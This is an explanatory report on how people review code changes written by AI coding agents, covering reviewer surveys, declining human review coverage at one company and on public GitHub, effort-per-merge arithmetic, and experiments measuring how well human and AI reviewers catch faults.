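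### How reviewers say they divide their time

The survey by Rahman and colleagues, published in October 2026, gives the most detailed account of how reviewers check code after submission. It covers 239 software practitioners from 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least 10 pull requests they believed were AI-authored. Each respondent answered the same questions about pull requests written by people and mainly by AI, so differences in experience or temperament between respondents can't explain the results.

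Before looking at pull requests in detail, reviewers trusted AI-authored ones less than those written by people. High or very high initial trust in the code was reported by 52.7% of reviewers for human-written changes and 15.5% for AI-authored ones. Low or very low trust was reported by 6.7% for human-written changes and 40.2% for AI-authored ones. A comparison of each reviewer's two answers shows that 64.9% trusted the AI-authored change less, 24.3% trusted both equally and 10.9% trusted the AI-authored change more.

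Respondents also ranked eight review activities from 1 (most time spent) to 8 (least). The table gives the average ranks, some of them calculated from the published differences.

| Review activity | Human-authored changes | AI-authored changes |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the purpose from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 |
| Reasoning about complicated logic | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code and context | 3.86 | 3.42 |
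| Checking tests for risky behaviour | 3.87 | 3.38 |
| Judging design and ease of maintenance | 4.75 | 5.30 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 |
| Running the code or exploring its behaviour | 5.98 | 4.91 |
| Coordinating with other people | 6.12 | 5.74 |

Reviewers gave higher priority to running the code, checking the tests and reading the surrounding code when a change was AI-authored, and lower priority to the description and to writing feedback. To verify complicated logic, 65.0% said they would run or inspect tests for an AI-authored change, compared with 52.1% for a human-authored one. More would rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% compared with 11.1%). Fewer would ask the person responsible to clarify it (50.0% compared with 70.9%), possibly because the person who prompted the agent may not be able to explain the code.

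These answers don't establish that AI-authored changes take longer to review because, as Rahman and colleagues point out, the rankings do not measure elapsed time. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on the description and 2 minutes running the code when a person wrote the change. If an agent's change takes 10 minutes and 15 minutes for the same steps, the description drops in the ranking even though it takes just as long, and the total rises from 12 minutes to 25. If the agent's change instead takes 4 minutes and 6 minutes, the ranking changes in the same way, but the total falls to 10 minutes.

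Respondents also selected about the same number of verification methods for human-authored changes (3.03) and AI-authored ones (2.90). However, running code and rewriting logic are probably slower than asking the author a question. Most respondents (61.1%) said they required more evidence before approving an AI-authored change. If they couldn't verify part of a change in the time they had, 43.9% would block an AI-authored one until someone resolved the doubt, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. AI-authored changes therefore seem likely to take longer to review, but the survey doesn't show how much longer.

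People also may not act on the distrust they report. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh et al. in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code change. The researchers gave the change either a human or an AI label and found no statistically supported effect on the developers' decisions. In real projects, though, reviewers may know who prompted the agent, and they have to live with the code they approve.

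### Reading code outside the change

Reviewers often have to read more than the changed lines, because a change can be correct on its own and still duplicate an existing function or break a convention used elsewhere. Among the 158 respondents who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-authored changes were harder to approve, the most common complaint was missing project context, which 64 (40.5%) mentioned.

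Farrag looked for signs of this wider reading in 92,042 review comments on agent-authored pull requests from 2,034 repositories. A program picked out names of files, functions and other items in each comment and looked them up in the repository as it stood before the change. One reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

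The program found such references to existing code outside the change in 6.5% of the comments. To estimate how many were coincidences, Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated repositories of similar size, where they matched in 1.1% to 1.4% of comments. In a sample checked by language models and people, about 82% of the references the program found on agents' pull requests were real, and it found about 59% of the real references. Adjusting for the false matches and the missed references would put the true share of comments at around 9%.

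These comments are more common in larger repositories. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment refers to outside code rise by a factor of 1.35 (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59), which would raise a share of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Most of the rise occurs between small repositories and those with about 3,000 code files, and the results for larger ones are too imprecise to show whether it continues. When Farrag used the checked sample to correct for the program's errors, the estimate fell to 1.22 (0.88 to 1.69), which makes the relationship with size less certain.

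Comments on people's pull requests in the same repositories show almost the same rise, with a factor of 1.41 compared with 1.40 for agents. This suggests that the rise is not specific to agents, even though they may see only part of a large repository. Some of Farrag's other comparisons show a slightly steeper rise for agents, but the difference depends on the statistical model. The rise may occur simply because larger repositories contain more existing code for reviewers to mention, whoever wrote the change. Giving agents a file of instructions about the project had no clear effect on the relationship.

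This seems inconsistent with the survey, in which reviewers said they gave more priority to the surrounding code when an AI had written the change. Both could be true, because a reviewer who reads five other files and finds no conflict has nothing to comment on. Farrag's comment counts can't be converted into minutes, because a reviewer could leave the same comment after remembering a useful function immediately or after looking for it for twenty minutes. The counts do show that review effort can depend on the size of the repository as well as the size of the change, so comparing projects by minutes per changed line is unlikely to be fair.

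### Effort per merged change

Rejected changes take up reviewers' time as well, so the cost of getting one change merged includes a share of the time spent on those that fail. Suppose people spend an average of a minutes on each change they merge and b minutes on each one they reject, and that they merge a share p of the changes they decide on. Out of N decided changes, they merge pN and reject (1 − p)N. The total effort is apN + b(1 − p)N minutes. Dividing by the pN merged changes gives

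effort per merged change = a + b(1 − p)/p.

The fraction (1 − p)/p is the number of rejected changes for each merged one. If a is 30 minutes and b is 20, the effort per merged change is 35 minutes when p is 0.8, because there is one rejection for every four merges. It rises to 50 minutes when p is 0.5 and 110 minutes when p is 0.2. As the merge rate falls, this effort rises slowly at first and then steeply. A fall from 90% to 80% adds about 3 minutes per merged change, while a fall from 30% to 20% adds about 33.

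Watanabe and colleagues found merge rates of 83.8% for Claude Code and 91.0% for people. At these rates, rejections would matter much less than the time spent on merged changes. If reviewers in both groups spend 30 minutes on each merged change and 20 on each rejected one, the total effort per merged change is 33.9 minutes for Claude Code and 32.0 for people, a difference of about 2 minutes. Spending 5 more minutes on each merged Claude Code change would add more review time than all of the additional rejections.

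The values of a and b can also change with p. A maintainer who closes unwanted pull requests after a glance may spend only 2 minutes on each, which reduces the review time per merged change from 50 minutes to 32 at a 50% merge rate. If reviewers correct faulty changes instead of rejecting them, p stays high and the extra work raises a. If reviewers become less careful, a falls and p may rise, so the review time per merged change falls while more faults get through.

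The formula so far covers only work done after submission. If the submitter also spends c minutes checking each change before submitting it, this adds c/p minutes per merged change, because the team needs an average of 1/p submissions for each merge. If c is 10, this adds 12.5 minutes at a merge rate of 80%, for a total of 47.5 minutes, and 20 minutes at a merge rate of 50%, for a total of 70 minutes.

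Submitters may also check changes that they then discard. To include this work, the team can divide the submitters' total checking time by the number of merged changes. In the earlier example, an agent writes 100 changes, 30 of them faulty. If the user submits them all and the reviewers catch every fault, the reviewers spend 38.6 minutes per merged change. If the user first spends 10 minutes testing each change and discards 25 faulty ones, the reviewers spend 31.4 minutes per merged change. But the user's testing adds 14.3 minutes, so the total rises to 45.7 minutes.

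In this example, the user's testing takes 1,000 minutes and saves the reviewers 500. Testing would save time overall only if each test took less than 5 minutes, or if it also shortened the reviews of the 70 sound changes by more than about 7 minutes each. It could still be worthwhile if reviewers are scarce and submitters have time to spare.

The 30- and 20-minute figures are invented, and none of the studies described here provides real ones. A team could estimate its own by choosing pull requests at random and asking everyone who works on them to record their time on the day they do the work. Random choice matters because people who pick their own examples are likely to remember the long, painful reviews and forget the two-minute ones.

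## Whether a human read the change

A team can make its review times look better by reviewing fewer changes. Suppose every change takes 20 hours from submission to merge because a colleague reads it first. The team then starts merging 60% of its changes immediately, without review, and the rest take 25 hours because reviewers are busier. The average time to merge falls from 20 hours to 10, even though reviewed changes now take longer.

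Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold then fell through early 2026. For pull requests with a comment from a person, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before volume started to climb. The overall figure recovered because fewer changes went through the slower human review. Review times are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many changes people reviewed, and how closely.

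### Coverage and depth

Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests. Colleagues comment on 21, approve 47 without comment and leave no review on 32. Human review coverage is 68%, made up of 21% substantive review and 47% silent approval. These shares add up only if a pull request that gets both a comment and a silent approval counts once, as substantive.

Coverage can be calculated as the share of merged pull requests that had a reviewer, or as the share of all submitted ones. The second includes changes still waiting for a first review, so coverage in the latest weeks looks lower than it will turn out to be. Both count a one-line fix the same as a new payment system. If a team reviews nine changes of 10 lines each and skips one of 910 lines, its coverage is 90%, but its reviewers have looked at no more than 9% of the lines.

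A count of unreviewed changes is even harder to interpret without the total number of changes. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites a Faros AI figure that merges with no review rose by 31.3%. If a team's total merges doubled over the same period, that increase would mean a smaller share of them went unreviewed.

### Cases the measures get wrong

A reviewer who reads a change carefully, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve" counts towards coverage but not towards substantive review. This is probably common, since much of the checking happens outside the review tool. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 of 200 respondents (62.5%) described deeper checks of AI-authored changes, such as examining the tests or running the code on their own machines.

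Trivial comments cause the opposite error. Under the usual definition, an approval with the comment "LGTM" ("looks good to me") counts as a substantive review. A minimum comment length would exclude "LGTM", but it would also exclude "off by one", which might be very useful. Counting only comments that led the author to change the code would leave out good questions that the author could answer without changing it. Researchers can estimate how many comments are trivial by reading a random sample, though this is slower.

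The hardest case is a reviewer who asks an AI system to review the change and pastes the output under their own name. The account belongs to a person, so bot filters miss it, and the review counts as human and substantive even if the reviewer read neither the code nor the output. Another reviewer might use the same output as a list of places in the code to study. One respondent in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* runs an AI model before the human review to catch common problems, so that people can concentrate on design. As more reviewers use AI, the share of reviews counted as substantive could hold steady while people read less.

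A more direct approach is to ask people about the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it. Those people must explain its design and behaviour without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. No one person has to know everything, but someone in the group must understand each key aspect. The audits are meant for laboratories that develop advanced AI, as a condition for continuing the work.

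A smaller version could help calibrate review records. A team could pick 50 silent approvals at random and, the next day, ask each reviewer what the change did and what could go wrong with it. The answers would give a rough estimate of how many silent approvals involved reading. After the first round, the estimate would probably be too high, because people who expect questions read more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues regard that effect as a benefit of audits, but it makes audits a poor way to observe ordinary behaviour.

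### A company that set out to double its pull requests

He and colleagues give the fullest account of how review coverage and depth change as AI writes more code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company they studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The version of the study dated 11 November 2026 covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers in 364 repositories, between January 2024 and April 2026.

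The researchers' difference-in-differences analysis covers the 564 developers active in at least three months. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the parallel trends assumption without proving it.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their preferred estimate is that adopting AI, and using it as much as developers did by April 2026, multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. Output rose about 12% on adoption, and the rest of that gain came as developers used AI more. The later gain is less certain, because more productive developers may tend to use it more.

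The study's baseline estimate is an increase of about 42%, modeled as a single average step. Two methods that never use existing adopters as a comparison group gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

For reviewers, the cause of the increase mattered less than its size. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The changes were also larger, with a median of 61 lines in April 2026 compared with 35 in early 2025. Review changed as follows:

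| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, so a category could grow in number even as its share fell. If the shares apply to the same months, the company's reviewers commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310. Silent approvals rose from about 50 to about 150, and pull requests with no visible human review rose from 11 to about 99.

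Individual reviewers show the same pattern. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers may have had enough attention for only about three such reviews a month and approved the rest with less care. Or they may have commented wherever they saw a problem and found few problems in the additional changes. The record is consistent with both explanations.

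Coverage also fell partly because the company chose, late in the study, to start sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. A missing human review therefore didn't necessarily mean that someone had neglected a duty. AI reviewers covered most of the pull requests that people no longer reviewed. Since 84% of all pull requests received AI review, at most 16% could have had neither human nor AI review.

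These review trends come from one company with no comparison group, and He and colleagues don't estimate how much of the change AI caused. A reorganisation or a new review policy could have lowered coverage even without AI. The timing and the tripled volume make AI the most likely main cause, but the 21-point fall in coverage isn't an estimate of its effect.

### AI-labelled changes compared with others

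The researchers also asked whether reviewers treated AI-authored changes differently. They compared pull requests with and without the company's "created-by-ai" label, using a model in which every author and every month has its own baseline. If one developer's changes always take twice as long to review, or everyone's take longer in December, that difference doesn't count as an effect of AI. The model also adjusts for the number of lines and files changed.

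After the company set its target, AI-labelled pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others. The wait for a first human review was about 15% longer, and the time from that review to merge or closure was about 20% longer. The total time from first commit to merge or closure was 22% longer. The number of review rounds was about the same.

AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review. The difference was 0.2 percentage points, well within chance, so reviewers don't seem to have skipped AI-authored changes in particular. As review coverage fell, human-written changes apparently lost reviewers too, as one would expect when all changes compete for the same people's time.

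He and colleagues take the extra comments, without extra rounds, as a sign that reviewers engaged more with AI-authored code. That is reasonable for the comments, but the 20% is elapsed time and could be mostly waiting. Developers may also have given AI more complicated tasks, which the adjustment for size would only partly capture. Automatic approval, by contrast, reduced the measured delay by speeding up many changes late in the study.

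### Merges and reverts

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers describe as a slight drift. It should have fallen sharply if reviewers had become stricter or the changes much worse. The share of pull requests that did not merge, however, rose from 9% to 15%, though some of those may still have been open when the data ended. AI-labelled pull requests merged about as often as others by the same authors. The researchers point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient.

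Reverts are more informative, because they happen after the merge. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly across the company. In the model's estimates, reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4 by April 2026, while all pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 1.8. Rapid growth makes the revert share look better than it is, because reverts come later than the changes they undo. If developers undo two of last month's 100 changes in a month with 120 new ones, the revert share is 1.7%, although 2% of the original changes failed.

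The study also found that AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely than others to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier work. This doesn't measure how often someone later undid an AI-authored change.

The researchers also checked what authors did after a merge. If AI-authored changes had more faults, their authors should have opened more bug fixes in the same repository soon afterwards. They did, but they also opened more new features, because they were busier in general. The difference between the two increases was 0.3 percentage points after 7 days and 0.6 after 14, and either could easily be due to chance. The data don't show which files each change touched, so a fix might be for unrelated code.

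He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. They don't claim that quality held up, since their measures miss undiscovered faults, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company may also have applied the AI label mostly to safer changes.

### Recorded reviews on public GitHub

Recorded human involvement appears much lower on public GitHub. Duma and colleagues examined the 33,596 agent-authored pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in the smaller set of repositories that had both. The percentages below come from the published counts and are shares of all pull requests in each column.

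| Recorded review | Agents, all repositories | Agents, shared repositories | People, shared repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 (61.4%) | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| AI only | 7,625 (22.7%) | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
| People only | 1,316 (3.9%) | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
| People and AI | 4,034 (12.0%) | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| Total | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

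The paper's text gives the shares of reviewed agent-authored pull requests as 58.77% with AI-only review, 10.14% with human-only review and 40.34% with mixed review. These add up to 109% because the mixed share is wrong. It should be 31.09%, or 4,034 of 12,975. Humans took part in reviewing 5,350 pull requests (human-only plus mixed), or 15.9% of all agent-authored pull requests, including those with no review.

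Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone approved it, so their 15.9% can't be compared with the 68% coverage at He and colleagues' company. Their measure is closer to substantive review, which was about 21% at that company. They also stress that maintainers may read changes without leaving a trace, so the share that nobody read is probably smaller than 61.4%, by an unknown amount.

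Some human comments are instructions to software. The researchers classified the comments using text rules, which agreed with manual labels for 772 of 800 comments. On agents' pull requests, 28.4% of human comments told an AI agent to do something and 7.1% were commands to other automation. The remaining 64.5% count as human review, which includes "LGTM" and "thanks" as well as detailed criticism.

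An instruction to an agent can still reflect careful reading. Someone who writes "@copilot fix the crash when the list is empty" has found a fault and asked for a correction. But "@copilot rebase", which asks the agent to update its change to the latest version of the code, requires no reading. Excluding all instructions to agents would especially understate review of agents' work, because these instructions make up 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests in the shared repositories, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests.

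In those repositories, people took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. These rates are nearly equal, so the low overall figure has more to do with where agents work than with maintainers ignoring agents' pull requests. Outside the shared repositories, 17,840 of the 23,980 agent-authored pull requests (74.4%) had no recorded review. Many of these repositories may belong to small teams or individuals who check their agent's work privately, but the counts don't show whether they do.

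Agarwal and colleagues give another reason to think that a minority of projects accounts for much of the unreviewed work. They calculated the share of merged pull requests that had no review for each project, and the median was close to 0% in every month, for both agents and people. The median can be this low even when most changes overall are unreviewed. If nine projects each merge 10 agent-authored changes with review and a tenth project merges 910 without review, 91% of all changes are unreviewed, but the median project's rate is 0%.

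The pooled figure is a better measure of how much code enters public software without a recorded review, while the per-project figure better reflects what an ordinary project does. Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents' pull requests were still less likely than people's to be reviewed, but that the gap was narrowing as the share of agents' pull requests merged without a review fell steadily over the study period.

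### Whether reviewers look less closely with practice

Coverage can improve while each review becomes less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least 10 agent-authored pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell. Inline comments fell 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's history to 0.79 in the last tenth.

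The median time from the opening of a pull request to the review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues, and suggest that people approve more by habit as their workload grows. The agents may instead have improved, in which case reviewers were right to approve more. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

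They argue that habit fits the evidence better, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.56. But better code would produce the same correlation. An approval usually needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so a reviewer who gets code with fewer faults will approve more and write less without becoming less careful. A better test would be to check whether the number of comments per approval falls over time, or to compare how many known faults reviewers catch early and late.

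Approvals of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% of reviews in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' pull requests rose, which helps to rule out a general loosening of standards. The rise also followed a reviewer's accumulated experience more closely than the calendar, which is some evidence against new agent versions as the explanation. However, teams may have learned over the same months which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. The study shows that approvals rose and written feedback shrank, but its evidence that reviewers' attention declined is only suggestive.

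### Thinner review at one company, heavier review across many

The results of He and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Chen and Stratton. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half. Across the 655 firms in the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, adopting coding agents raised comments per pull request by 38.6% and labour spent on review by 43.4%.

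The difference in volume could explain much of this. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, review labour grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests. If the company He and colleagues studied had also expanded its review labour by 43.4%, its 3.1-fold rise in pull requests would have left 54% less labour for each. Two organisations could therefore increase review labour by the same proportion in response to agents, yet one would spend more on each pull request and the other less.

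The studies also measure different things. The average number of comments per pull request can rise while fewer pull requests get any. Suppose reviewers used to write two comments on each of 39 pull requests out of 100, and now write five on each of 21. The average rises 35%, from 0.78 to 1.05, although the substantive share drops from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers may also have written some of the additional comments in Chen and Stratton's data, whereas He and colleagues count only comments by people towards substantive review.

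Company policy probably matters too. The company that He and colleagues studied allowed AI review and automatic approval to take over some of the work. A firm that requires a colleague's approval for every change can't reduce the share of changes that humans review this way, so its queue grows or its reviewers work more. The two studies agree on waiting times. Review spans grew across the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, and in the study by He and colleagues, changes that still received written human comments took longer than before.

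Another reason may be how far adoption had gone. In an earlier post about interactive tools such as Copilot and Cursor, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the date it began using a business licence. If they date the adoption of coding agents similarly, their averages include many firms whose engineers use agents only occasionally. At He and colleagues' company, AI-authored changes had grown to about 90% of the total by the end, which may be a much larger share than at most of the 655 firms.

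Chen and Stratton compare adopters with other firms, which gives stronger evidence of what agents cause on average, but an average can hide firms where review collapsed. He et al. examine individual reviews in detail, but only at one unusually ambitious company. Researchers with data on many firms could test the volume explanation by calculating human coverage and substantive review for each firm. If volume is the reason, both should fall mainly at firms where pull requests have grown much faster than the number of reviewers.

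## What human review contributes

A team may know how many changes people review, and how closely, but not what it would lose if they stopped reviewing. Review has several possible benefits, and each needs its own measure.

| Possible benefit | What a team can measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | Share of known faults that reviewers find | Nobody knows how many faults ordinary changes contain |
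| Stopping unwanted or out-of-scope changes | Changes that reviewers refuse or cut back | Someone has to judge whether each refusal was right |
| Improving design | How hard the code is to modify later | The effect can take years to appear |
| Spreading knowledge | Whether people other than the author can explain the code | The review record doesn't contain the answer |
| Making someone answerable | Whether a named person responds when the change fails | A person can approve a change without understanding it |

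Defects are the easiest of these to count, so most research concentrates on them. That may undervalue review, because reviewers care about the other benefits too. Respondents in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* said their willingness to review an AI-authored change depended partly on whether an identifiable person would maintain the code after it merged.

### Research from before coding agents

Doubts about how well review finds bugs predate coding agents. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft, and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, but reviews dealt with defects less than expected. The reviews also spread knowledge of the code and made team members more aware of each other's work.

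Czerwonka et al. (2015) also studied Microsoft and went further. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), they concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors, and are mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied the finished software, rather than the review comments, in three open-source projects: Qt, VTK and ITK. They estimate that low review coverage leaves a component with up to two additional defects after release, and that low reviewer participation leaves it with up to five.

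These findings can all be right. If only one comment in 50 identifies a serious bug, 1,000 comments still identify 20. Authors may also check their work more carefully when they know a colleague will read it, which would prevent defects without producing any comments. However, the link between review and quality could have another cause. A team that is short of time may skip reviews and also test badly, so its components would have more defects even if review had no effect.

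### What reviewers raise on agents' changes

In *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, Haider and Zimmermann analysed 19,450 inline comments on 3,177 agent-authored pull requests in AIDev's curated subset. They used software to find clusters of similar wording, then merged these into 12 themes with help from GPT-5. A smaller language model, Gemma 3, assigned each comment to a theme. It agreed with a human annotator on 78.6% of 571 comments (kappa = 0.73).

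The model produced usable labels for 19,007 comments. The largest theme was functional correctness, logic and feature development (38.5%), followed by restructuring and simplifying code (14%), documentation (11.4%), style (10.3%) and requests to undo or restore something (10%). Security accounted for 2.9%.

This suggests that people reviewing agents' changes do more than look for bugs. Their requests to undo something can remove unwanted changes, and their comments on restructuring can improve the design. The theme behind the 38.5% also includes suggestions about how to build a feature, so the figure isn't a count of defects. Documentation comments made up 13.0% of comments on accepted pull requests and 10.1% on rejected ones. Haider and Zimmermann suggest that reviewers are willing to spend time on such refinements when the core of a change is sound.

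It is also unclear how many of the comments came from people. Haider and Zimmermann don't describe removing comments by bots, and Duma and colleagues found that more than half of the reviewed agent-authored pull requests in the same subset had only AI reviewers. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) started with 9,403 comments on accepted agent-authored pull requests and kept 2,735 (29%) after removing comments that were by bots or agents, not in English, or without substance, such as "LGTM". The 12 themes may therefore describe what AI reviewers look for as much as what human reviewers look for.

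*From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) gives separate figures for human reviewers, based on 18,000 code reviews. Correctness and reliability made up 44.4% of actionable human comments, security 19.1% and design 3.6%. The security share is more than six times Haider and Zimmermann's, perhaps because the two studies define categories differently or cover different kinds of software.

### Experiments with known faults

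Review comments can't show how many faults reviewers missed. Researchers need code whose faults they already know to measure that. Several recent experiments have used such code, but none of those described here measured how often professional reviewers find known faults in changes written by today's coding agents.

In the largest study, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three came from earlier studies of code review and contained eight planted bugs in total. AI wrote the fourth, which had no planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the engineers were told that the author had used AI, and this made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author. Describing the author as a principal engineer instead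 of a junior one raised the ratings of identical code by about 0.15 standard deviations.

Butler and colleagues report ratings and numbers of comments, but not how many of the eight bugs the engineers found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners while they reviewed four short files with planted faults. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed parts of it to an AI tool. The participants looked at the labelled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. Their eyes jumped about the same distance between points with and without a label, which suggests that they read equally thoroughly. The study didn't measure how many faults the participants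 found. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) planted bugs in AI-written code, mostly small and plausible, but its participants were students working on programming problems.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) provides the closest thing to a detection rate. In that study, developers checked code they had just asked an AI to write, and only 2 of 14 (14%, 95% confidence interval about 4% to 40%) caught security problems that their instructions hadn't mentioned. One saw that the AI had taken a user's identity from the submitted form, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other asked the AI whether it had any further security concerns.

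In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. None produced a fully secure program either way, although they knew the researchers would evaluate security, and many didn't realise their code was still insecure. This is a good reason for a second check, but a colleague reviewing the code might miss the same problems.

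In METR's study, maintainers rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests, which is better evidence that experienced reviewers notice problems in AI-written code that tests miss. The study doesn't give a detection rate either, because nobody knew in advance how many faults the patches contained.

### What people add to an AI reviewer

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used real bugs from project histories instead of planted ones. Their benchmark has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories. In half of the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the rest, someone reported it afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its top five findings in 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, or 71.9% overall.

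Together, people and the AI would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, including all of those taken from human reviews and 64.2% of the rest. People add about 10 percentage points to what the AI finds alone, but this figure depends on the researchers' choice to take half of the benchmark's bugs from human reviews. People would have added 4 points if they had caught 20% of the bugs, and 16 points if they had caught 80%. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered.

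Yang and colleagues also report that people were better than the AI reviewers at catching maintainability problems, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. The way the benchmark was built could explain some of this. Users can't see untidy code, so maintainability problems will mostly enter the data through reviewers' comments, which count as human successes. Severe failures, such as crashes, are more likely to enter through users' later reports, which count as human misses.

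### The counterfactual problem

A defect that a reviewer catches never causes an incident. Suppose one team submits 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and its reviewers catch 12. Another team submits 100 changes, 8 of them faulty, and its reviewers catch none. Both teams end up with 8 faulty changes in their software, and their incident records could be identical, even though review stopped 12 faulty changes for the first team and none for the second.

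The number of faults that reviewers catch is an imperfect measure of what review contributes. It may overstate the contribution, since a later test might have caught some of the 12 faults anyway, or understate it, since authors may take more care when they know someone will read their work.

Comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones can be even more misleading, because teams review risky changes more carefully. Suppose 100 of 1,000 risky changes are faulty and review catches half of them, leaving 50. Suppose also that 10 of 1,000 safe, unreviewed changes are faulty. The reviewed changes then cause five times as many problems as the unreviewed ones, even though review prevented 50 faults.

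A team can estimate how many defects reviewers miss by planting some. It adds defects to real or realistic changes, counts how many the reviewers find, and removes the rest before they reach users. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted defects, the detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 54%. If they also find 12 genuine defects in the same changes, there were probably about 30 (12 divided by 0.4), of which they missed about 18.

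This calculation assumes that genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones. The choice of planted faults can determine the result. In the experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught from 0% to 100% of planted bugs, depending on the model and on how much industry knowledge was needed to spot the bug. One bug divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the insurance convention. Human reviewers without that knowledge would probably miss it too.

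A team can also estimate the number of missed faults without planting any, by having two people review the same changes independently. Suppose the first finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first reviewer detects 60% of faults and that there are about 20 in total (12 divided by 0.6). Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. If both tend to notice the same obvious faults, the true number remaining is higher.

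Randomised review measures the effect on the software more directly. After a change is submitted, a computer decides at random whether a person must review it, and the team compares the outcomes of the two groups. The decision has to come after submission so that authors can't adjust how much care they take. The trial would also have to be large. If serious faults affect 1% of unreviewed changes and 0.5% of reviewed ones, the team needs about 4,700 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few teams would let changes to a payment system skip review for an experiment, so the result would mainly apply to low-risk changes.

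A natural experiment uses a difference in review that arose for reasons unrelated to the study. For example, a company might drop mandatory review in one department and keep it in another, and a researcher could compare the two using difference-in-differences. This comparison can include riskier changes, but the company may have dropped review in that department because its code was already unusually reliable, or the department may have added new tests in the same month.

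### Why the usual outcome measures miss harm

Randomised trials and natural experiments still need a way to detect harm after the merge. The three usual measures each miss some of it.

Reverts mostly capture faults noticed quickly. Once other code depends on a change, correcting the fault with a new change is often easier than undoing the old one. The stable share of reverts at He and colleagues' company is therefore little evidence about problems noticed later. Some reverts have nothing to do with faults, such as those made when a company postpones a feature.

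Bug reports cover more, but users have to notice a problem and bother to report it. A flaw that exposes private data may cause no visible symptoms, so an unchanged level of bug reports, as in Chen and Stratton's study, can't rule out such flaws.

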